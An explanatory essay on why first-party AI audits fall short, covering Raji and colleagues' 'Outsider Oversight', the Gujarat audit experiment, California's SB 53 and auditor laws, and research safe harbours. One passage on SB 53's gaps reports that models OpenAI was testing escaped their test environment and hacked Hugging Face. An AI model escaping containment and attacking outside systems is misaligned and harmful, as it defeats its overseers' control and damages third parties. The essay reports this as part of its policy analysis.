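# "Outsider Oversight": why first-party AI audits are not enough

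## What the 2022 paper argues, and why it finds self-assessment inadequate

An algorithmic audit compares how an automated system behaves with what people would expect from a law, a technical standard or the maker's own claims. These systems screen tenants and job applicants, match faces, or select which advertisements a person sees. Over the past decade, legislators in Europe and the United States have tried to require checks on them, and have had to decide who should carry them out.

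*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that a company cannot be the only one to audit itself, and that hiring an auditor does not by itself solve the problem. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the paper with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford University. They start from cases in which outsiders (academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators and specialised law firms) had exposed biased outcomes in online advertising, tenant screening, criminal justice, hiring and public health. Lawsuits and congressional hearings followed, and some companies withdrew or redesigned their products. Yet the policies of the time, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act, tended to centre on audits "commissioned, executed, paid for and controlled by the companies being targeted".

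### Kinds of audit, kinds of oversight

By convention, in a first-party audit, a company examines its own product; in technology firms, internal AI ethics teams often do this. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contract partner, or someone that partner hires, examines the product, usually to check contract terms. An example is a public agency testing a face recognition system for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is a body engaged for the purpose and presented as independent, whoever pays it. Facebook commissioned one in 2018 from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does another kind of third-party audit when it examines a medical AI tool before the tool goes on sale.

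The distinction between internal and external oversight depends instead on ties to the auditee, the company under audit. Oversight is internal if the people doing it are employed by or under contract to the auditee, and external if they are neither. A third-party audit by a hired consultant is therefore still internal oversight. A journalist who investigates an advertising system uninvited provides external oversight, though few people would call it an audit.

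Raji and colleagues do not always use these terms this way. Their "third parties" often include the uninvited journalists and campaigners, which leaves a gap in the argument. The discoveries they open with came largely from people nobody had appointed, but most of the schemes they go on to study rely on formally appointed auditors. The outsiders' success is a reason to want independent scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence that a formal audit regime would have found the same faults.

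### Five complaints about the audits of 2022

Many rules at the time listed what an audit must contain and assumed that the company would carry it out. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 set minimum contents for an impact assessment, and the UK's data protection regulator even described the graphs and calculations it wanted to see. Such requirements suit insiders, who have the access needed to make the measurements. Algorithmic impact assessments, which ask more open-ended questions about a system's consequences, had the same weakness. Even where the guidance called for consulting affected people, the company arranged the consultation and interpreted the answers. New York City's rule on hiring software, another of the paper's examples, fits less well because the city's proposal called for an independent auditor, though it left open who would select and vet that auditor.

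Internal audits also tend to overlook people who are affected by a product without being its customers. A company that sells policing software attends to the police who use it, but residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol may want something quite different. Raji made this point a year earlier in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), adding that companies usually run such checks before a system is in use and rarely publish them. The choice of what to measure can limit an audit further. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, of concentrating on fairness metrics and giving less attention to harder matters such as privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked at all.

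Companies also have a conflict of interest when they audit themselves. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, a technology that later proved central to the company's product plans. At Facebook, managers reportedly suppressed staff warnings about bias and misinformation. These conspicuous cases cannot show how often companies hide bad news, and the Google researchers were not formally auditing a finished product. But the cases do show that an insider's findings reach the public only if the employer allows it. The paper's firmer evidence on conflicts of interest comes from studies of how auditors in other industries are paid.

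The fourth complaint is that the proposals that did provide for outsiders admitted too few of them. The EU's Digital Services Act reserved outside access to platform data for academic researchers, whose interest in novel questions may not match the needs of the people a system harms. US bills relied on the Federal Trade Commission, which lacked the staff. The 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have given it 75 new posts.

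The paper's last complaint is that thin public capacity had already led to failures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, had tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. It first measured these differences in 2019, after the Gender Shades study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had exposed such gaps in commercial face analysis. NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The FDA largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data when it assessed medical AI. Neither agency worked for the vendors, and NIST also had a testing programme and access to the systems, yet both fell short. Independence alone would therefore not have been enough.

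### What thirteen other audit schemes have in common

Raji and colleagues then turn to industries with a longer history of auditing. They compare 13 US schemes (two first-party, one second-party and ten third-party) on five features of design:

- **Target and scope:** how a scheme picks whom to audit, and against what criteria.
- **Independence:** who selects and pays the auditor, and whether auditors must rotate between clients.
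- **Privileges:** the auditor's special permissions and protections, above all access to premises, records or systems.
- **Professional standards:** rules of method and conduct, together with accreditation, the recognition by an official or professional body that an auditor is competent.
- **Action after the audit:** recommendations, repairs and disclosure.

The ten third-party schemes compare as follows on four of the points that the paper records.

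| Scheme | Which targets | Who selects and pays the auditor | Accreditation required | Public disclosure required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications products already on sale | Random sample | Auditee | Yes | No |
| Medical device manufacturers | By risk | Auditee | Yes | No |
| Children's products | All | Auditee | Yes | No |
| Organic labelling | All | Auditee | Yes | No |
| Financial statements | All | Auditee | Yes | No |
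| Greenhouse gas reports (California) | All | Auditee | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation whistleblower disclosures | By complaint | Regulator | No | No |
| Clinical trials | By complaint | Regulator | No | No |
| Drugs already on sale | By risk or complaint | Regulator | No | Yes |
| Nursing homes | All | Regulator | No | Yes |

Every third-party scheme in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor also requires the auditor to be accredited. When the regulator chooses and pays, public officials carry out the audit and need no separate accreditation. Lawmakers who let the audited company pay seem to have wanted some other control over the auditor. This pattern in how governments design audit schemes does not establish that accreditation makes a paid auditor honest.

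All 13 schemes give the auditor some way to see information that would otherwise stay confidential, through laboratory tests, site visits or inspection of records. Outside examiners of AI products usually had no right to such access in 2022, and some faced legal threats for seeking it. Nearly all the schemes also give the auditor specific standards to check against. An organic farm, for example, must meet a federal definition of organic. Only two schemes, financial audits and California's greenhouse gas checks, require auditor rotation.

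The classification is coarse in places. The table lists no public disclosure for financial audits, yet the paper notes elsewhere that anyone can read companies' audit reports in the Securities and Exchange Commission's database. A larger problem is that every auditor paid by the auditee is private and every auditor paid by the regulator is public, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of who pays from the effect of holding public office.

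The paper's central result, drawn from this survey, is that an audit that counts as third-party by the usual definition "may be functionally indistinguishable" from one the company ran itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine and see, and has to do little in response to the report. HireVue's audit by the consultancy ORCAA came close to this. ORCAA reviewed the documentation of a single job assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue required anyone who wanted to read the results to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

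Raji and colleagues chose the word "may" carefully, because they reasoned from a comparison of designs and from separate studies of each feature, and did not measure weak third-party audits against first-party ones. They also concede that the features may interact, so that access, for instance, might matter only when the auditor is also independent. Their evidence is selective and mostly American, and it mixes government inspections with private audits, which they justify by arguing that inspectors and auditors look for the same defects. They deliberately leave open whether legislation, regulation, enforcement or self-regulation should bring in the reforms.

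### Two misreadings

"Outsider Oversight" objects to relying on internal audits alone, not to the audits themselves, whose value it says is well understood in finance. Raji had herself made the case for internal audits as lead author, with Andrew Smart, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others, of *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which set out an end-to-end framework for audits inside a company. The 2022 paper cites that work when it describes the limits of the method. It says that internal auditors measure a product against compliance requirements and the company's own AI principles, and are unlikely to pick up the main concerns of people outside the company.

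"Outsider Oversight" concludes that audits alone, even by outsiders, probably will not deliver accountability, and it warns against treating the word "audit" as a "magic incantation". Its example is Clearview AI, a face recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. An accuracy test does not assess how Clearview obtained its photographs of faces, which was the subject of legal action in several jurisdictions.

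### The case for letting companies assess themselves

Companies know their systems best and already have the access that outsiders must negotiate for. The paper itself says that governments lack the staff to inspect everyone. It quotes Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and technology investor, who argued in a 2021 podcast that audits make sense because no government can evaluate every company in person. He said that reporting on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters had generally guided firms toward better behaviour, and that audits might work even better than regulation if watchdogs published their findings and shareholders came to care about them.

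Raji and colleagues answer that ESG is a warning. The label covers global warming, labour practices, executive pay, diversity and more, so ESG audits are expensive, it is unclear what they cover, and a certificate can become "cheap talk". They cite a 2012 study by Eccles and others of climate reporting by US companies. Despite official guidance, some companies disclosed nothing about climate change, some pasted in boilerplate, and others gave detailed figures on emissions and energy use. This is good evidence that vague standards produce uneven reports, but it does not settle whether ESG reporting changed how companies behave, which was Lee's claim. The paper is also a little unfair to him, since it presents his remark as praise for internal audits when the words it quotes are about "third party watch dogs". The disagreement is narrower than it looks, and concerns whether watchdogs and shareholders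 can do their part when the company decides what they see.

California has since put a version of the argument from expertise into law. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies mainly to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. It argues that the state should therefore let companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and that government bodies should check the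 claims. Two of its writers, Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped write the California report, so they are defending an approach they helped develop.

The parts of California's SB 53 that rely on developers to assess and report their own risks are well developed. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, though statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

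The law does much less to provide for verification. It sets no standard that a framework must meet, and it does not assign anyone to routinely test models or compare a company's conduct with its published framework. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved, but the text appears to allow it to report no involvement at all. An earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had set the start date at 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025, the bill's sponsors had dropped the audit requirement to meet opponents' concerns and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

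*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that this leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Events in 2026 supported part of this criticism. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, and the public learned of it from OpenAI. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging among other things that it had answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) does not connect the suit to SB 53, and no court has ruled on the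 allegations. If the allegations are true, even an investigator with legal powers can struggle to check a company that controls the evidence.

Ziosi and colleagues, who support "trust but verify", accept part of the argument, writing that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent AI verifiers and auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Two months later his administration recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Those proposals are not yet law.

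## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

Even independent testing, which California's administration now recommends, requires someone to hire the tester. In every scheme with private third-party auditors that Raji and colleagues surveyed, the company under audit selects and pays the auditor. This auditee-pays model is convenient because the company that creates the risk pays for the audit and the government needs no budget for it. But it also gives auditors several reasons to be lenient with their clients.

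### How a paying client influences an audit

An auditor who reports many faults may lose the client to someone more lenient, so auditors who want steady work have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Competition between auditors makes the problem worse. Car owners who can choose their own vehicle inspector, for example, tend to choose lenient ones, and one study found that they were significantly less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had reported unfavourably on their car. "Outsider Oversight" cites this work and describes similar patterns in research on credit ratings, supply chains and accounting. It gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

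The auditor may also hope to sell the client something else. Causholli and colleagues found in 2014 that financial auditors did worse work when a client seemed willing to buy other services from them later. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell to drivers passed more cars that should have failed. Consultants who advised on executive pay recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they also sold the executives' firms other services. One study in the survey at least partly disagrees with these findings. When accounting firms with other services to sell wrote independent expert reports for takeover targets, their reports were no worse than anyone else's.

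Familiarity with a client can make an auditor more lenient, even when no sale is at stake. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Credit rating teams made less accurate assessments when they dealt directly with the client. Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial, however hard they try. If they are right, changing how auditors are paid would do little to make them impartial.

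### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to change the market for pollution audits. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the board.

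The system's rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, barred audit firms from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the price plants paid, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

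The study covered all 473 plants that appeared subject to the audit rule in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 the researchers placed 233 of them, at random, in a new scheme for two years, and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
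- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

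At plants that still hired their own auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while re-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better recruitment does not explain the result, because some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time and reported more violations under the new scheme, where they had an incentive to be impartial.

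About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than in the comparison group (the standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread). The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had reason to think those readings were genuine. The pattern fits the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. Honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

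Raji and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence about the effect of who pays the auditor, but the experiment changed the source of the fee together with its size, the choice of auditor and the re-checks. Every plant in the new scheme got all these changes at once, except accuracy pay, which came a year later, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from any one of them. The paper also describes the pool as government-distributed money, but the researchers who ran the experiment had raised the money for the study.

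Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A central pool achieves little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of the work, and a generous fee without re-checks leaves room for a bribe. They also found weaker, non-experimental evidence on the separate parts. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked on a reading also became more accurate at plants outside the scheme, presumably because they expected checks there too.

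The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the auditee-pays model as Gujarat ran it, but it does not show that payment alone matters. It also shows that credentials do not guarantee accurate audits. Gujarat's auditors were certified and could work for each client only for a limited time, yet more than a quarter of their readings falsely showed compliance.

In January 2015 the regulator adopted random allocation, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic experts, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2019). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the study with the reform. 3ie helped to fund the experiment and all four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network, so neither organisation is a neutral judge of the study's influence. But the regulator's decision shows that a government agency was willing to run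 such a scheme outside an experiment.

### Rotation and expertise

Evidence is mixed on whether replacing auditors every few years keeps familiarity from making them lenient. One study of financial audits found few benefits when the partner in charge changed. But it also found that companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, which suggests that new partners notice errors their predecessors missed.

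Rotation also means losing what an auditor has learned about a company. Raji and colleagues give the example of housing advertisements on a large online platform, where an auditor might need a long time to understand how the company organises its data. Studies of food safety describe the same trade-off. Inspectors who visit a site often may learn more about it, but they also face more pressure from its managers and more opportunities for bribery.

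An auditor can also be wrong without being compromised. Food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. In supply chains, better-trained audit teams found significantly more violations. A rule that replaces an experienced auditor with an untrained one could therefore make an audit less accurate while making it more independent.

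### Enron and the PCAOB

Unlike Gujarat, the US left companies paying their own financial auditors. Enron, an energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both consulting and auditing. Many observers think Andersen's fear of losing a very lucrative client contributed to the reckless accounting through which Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

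The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a private non-profit corporation with legal powers to decide who may audit US public companies, inspect the auditors' work, investigate misconduct and impose fines. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation of audit firms, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

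Supervision nevertheless seems to help. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found that auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work than auditors the board was not allowed to inspect, typically those of foreign companies registered in the United States. Another found that inspections raised quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. The summaries give no effect sizes, and auditors the board can't inspect may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, this research complicates the paper's advice that companies should ideally not select or pay their auditors, because audits appear able to improve somewhat while companies do both, provided that somebody with the power to punish bad work is checking it.

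### The hiring-software audits and the paper's proposals

AI auditors had no such supervisor in 2022. HireVue had set the narrow scope of ORCAA's audit and announced the results through its own public relations channels. Pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, helped frame the questions for what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". The arrangement restricted how much of the results the auditors could share.

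The companies influenced both audits by helping to decide what the auditors would examine. Raji and colleagues do not allege that either auditor reported anything false. A second inspector with the same instruments can expose a fabricated reading, as in Gujarat, but repeating a test reveals nothing about what the first auditor did not examine. An AI audit would therefore need protection against a client's influence over its scope as well as its results.

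The paper mainly proposes an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. The board would set the expected scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors who broke the rules. It could also decide whether to require auditor rotation and whether to ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The paper also suggests that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. The EU was moving in the opposite direction at the time, as the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act defined auditors as "independent" even though the audited platforms chose and paid them.

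Raji and colleagues would rather have a professional body accredit auditors than have the government license them, for three reasons. First, demand for AI audits is likely to grow, and licensing tends to reduce the supply of practitioners. Second, government agencies lack the staff, expertise and agility to inspect everything. Third, a regulator can still supervise accredited auditors. In food safety, for example, the FDA may withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to public-interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics.

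"Outsider Oversight" supports its case against licensing better than its case for accreditation. Several studies found that changes in licensing requirements for accountants made no meaningful difference to quality, and that stricter rules for dentists did not improve patients' average outcomes. The results for teachers were mixed. For accreditation, the paper mainly observes that it is common, but Gujarat's certified auditors show that a common safeguard can fail. The power to withdraw accreditation may matter more than the requirement to hold it, if someone uses that power.

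### California's two laws

California's new laws concentrate on the auditor's qualifications. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI models and systems. In his office's release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said that these organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the scheme, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

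AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Governor Newsom's office said the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

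A register lets the state see who is auditing and, if it can remove people from the register, discipline them. It is a step towards an oversight board. However, neither McNerney's office nor the governor's announced any change in who selects or pays the auditor, and SB 813's voluntary scheme does not require developers to have an audit. Illinois went further on that point in July by requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers.

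The Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade association, opposed both California bills. It argued that they would create separate Californian rules for auditing and standards while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to regulatory fragmentation, Xinhua reported. The association represents companies that may have to undergo these audits, but its concern is reasonable because an auditor might have to satisfy several sets of rules to examine one model. OpenAI, which also has a direct interest, supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. Waiting for wider standards also has a drawback, because the largest developers are already hiring auditors.

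### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed a two-page accord on AI safety. They agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board of directors to receive all the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

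The clause on external audits commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The auditor is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The quoted clause uses "independent" twice without defining it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a developer hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Her criticism still fits the quoted wording, and her example resembles Enron, where the same firm did both consulting and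 auditing.

The companies have since set themselves a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each to hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027, each aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will thus choose their auditors two years before California has to open its register. Independent directors may protect an auditor from the managers whose work it criticises, but they still sit on the board of the company that pays the auditor.

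### Other ways to pay, and the shortage of experts

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. In the meantime, it recommends disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation and would set standards subject to final government approval. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could win business from an audit requirement, so the contributors' support for audits is less telling than their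 support for limits on auditors.

Pooled fees would come closest to the Gujarat scheme. A clearinghouse could collect money from developers, assign an auditor to each and pay for the work, so that no developer could dismiss an auditor over a bad report. But Gujarat's plants did not finance the pool, so they could not threaten it. A fund that depended on voluntary payments from a few AI companies could run short if one of them withdrew, so contributions would probably have to be compulsory. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to join the scheme than it could use.

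Public auditors would have no commercial client, but they would still need staff. In the older industries that Raji and colleagues surveyed, agencies with limited capacity tended to respond to complaints or signs of risk instead of inspecting everyone. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit, partly to avoid relying entirely on government for expertise and speed.

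The people who rely on an audit could also pay for it. Credit ratings offer some evidence, because some agencies charge the company that issues the debt and others charge investors. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers appeared to have more business at stake. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, philanthropists and the AI companies should fund public assessments of how good the audits and auditors are. That money would pay for something like Gujarat's re-checks, while developers could keep paying for the audits.

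A common objection to these arrangements is that too few experts exist outside the companies. Strict independence rules could make the shortage worse, since a waiting period keeps out the engineers who have most recently worked on frontier models. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit organisations subcontract or form consortia when no single one has all the necessary skills, and that accreditation come in tiers and specialities. Desai similarly wants to combine technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, with assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls.

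The shortage of experts is a good reason to phase in a requirement, but a weaker reason to let each company pick its own auditor, because a central body could assign the same few experts. The shortage might even strengthen an auditor's position, if a developer that dismissed one could not easily find another. But there are also few frontier developers, so an auditor that offended one could lose much of its income.

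## What the auditor may see, and protection against legal retaliation

Even an independent auditor can assess only what they are allowed to examine. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access to data and algorithms the most significant weakness of AI auditing. They base this judgment on a comparison with the 13 older schemes, all of which give auditors access to some confidential material. They do not measure the weaknesses against one another.

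### Inspections of factories, hospitals and nursing homes

An auditor who is allowed in may still not see what matters. In 2000 Dara O'Rourke studied how the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers monitored factory working conditions, and found that its audits missed several major violations. O'Rourke attributed this partly to managers screening the information and interviews available to the auditors. An AI company could similarly choose which model version, logs or employees an auditor sees.

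Advance notice also helps the company being inspected. In a study of 205 National Health Service hospitals in England, patients found the hospitals cleaner during periods when inspections took place, so an inspector would have seen them at their best. In research on nursing homes, unannounced inspections gave better information about the quality of care, while announced ones could be better for finding organisational problems.

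Raji and colleagues also treat the PCAOB study described earlier as evidence about access, since it suggests that opening the records to a regulator as well as to the auditor helps. But the study does not separate the effect of inspection from the effect of the board's power to punish.

### Legal threats against uninvited auditors

People who audit without an invitation risk a lawsuit. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), lets companies sue anyone who uses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorisation, and many violations are also crimes. Companies can use their terms of service to forbid methods an audit needs, such as scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people do not violate it merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The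 ruling reduced the risk, but a researcher may still have to pay a lawyer to find out whether a study would break the law.

Companies have used legal pressure against outsiders who study or monitor them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist demand to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements, and cut off their access. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, faced a legal threat over its study of Instagram's algorithm, and its researchers said that Facebook, Instagram's owner, had shut the project down. Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that monitored it.

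Cooperation did not always work better. Social scientists who tried to get data directly from Facebook faced long delays, then received incomplete files with no clear guide to the fields. Fair housing groups, a union and others gained access to study discrimination in Facebook's advertising only as part of a legal settlement.

"Outsider Oversight" says little about how to protect such people. Its one passage on liability suggests that professional standards could limit the conditions under which auditors are liable. Auditors could lose their credentials if they sold a company's information to competitors, used its data for other purposes or neglected security and privacy. The paper does not explain which legal claims these standards would block, or whether they would protect a journalist without auditing credentials. A professional body also cannot by itself stop a company from suing.

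### Safe harbours

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, worked out a fuller scheme for generative AI. They asked developers for two promises to people who test released models in good faith:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company would treat the testing as authorised under the CFAA and waive any terms of service that forbid it. It would also make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.
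- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would make all reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would reinstate those it had wrongly penalised after a transparent appeal.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The second promise matters because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers requires an account. Researchers can test a model on their own machines if its weights, the numbers set during training, can be downloaded. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found a plagiarism problem in its image generator. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that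 their account of researchers' fears comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do this work, so it cannot show how common suspensions were or how many people the rules deterred entirely.

Some developers offered safe harbours in early 2024, but these mostly covered research on traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. The companies still prohibited tests of whether a model could be made to produce hate speech or ignore its safeguards. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so they could deny protection to researchers whose findings might embarrass them.

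Malicious users could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, which researchers would have to justify afterwards, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would not be protected. Universities or non-profits could also vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. But the company would still in effect decide who qualifies if it could pick friendly vetters, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

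OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but left some doubt about which activities these phrases covered. A company's promise also cannot prevent prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not clearly protect someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council called for laws that explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination, toxicity and other harmful outputs. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposed standard reports for AI flaws and company disclosure programmes that include a safe harbour.

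### Researchers' rights in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some outsiders a right to data that does not depend on a company's promise. Under Article 40, very large online platforms and search engines must open data to "vetted" researchers. These researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and study risks to society as a whole (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, 2024). They must also show that they need the data and publish their results free of charge, and each approval covers only one project. Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to extend the right to non-profits and investigative journalists. Under Article 37, the auditors whom platforms hire for their compulsory annual audits have a separate right of access to relevant data and premises, and to answers to their questions.

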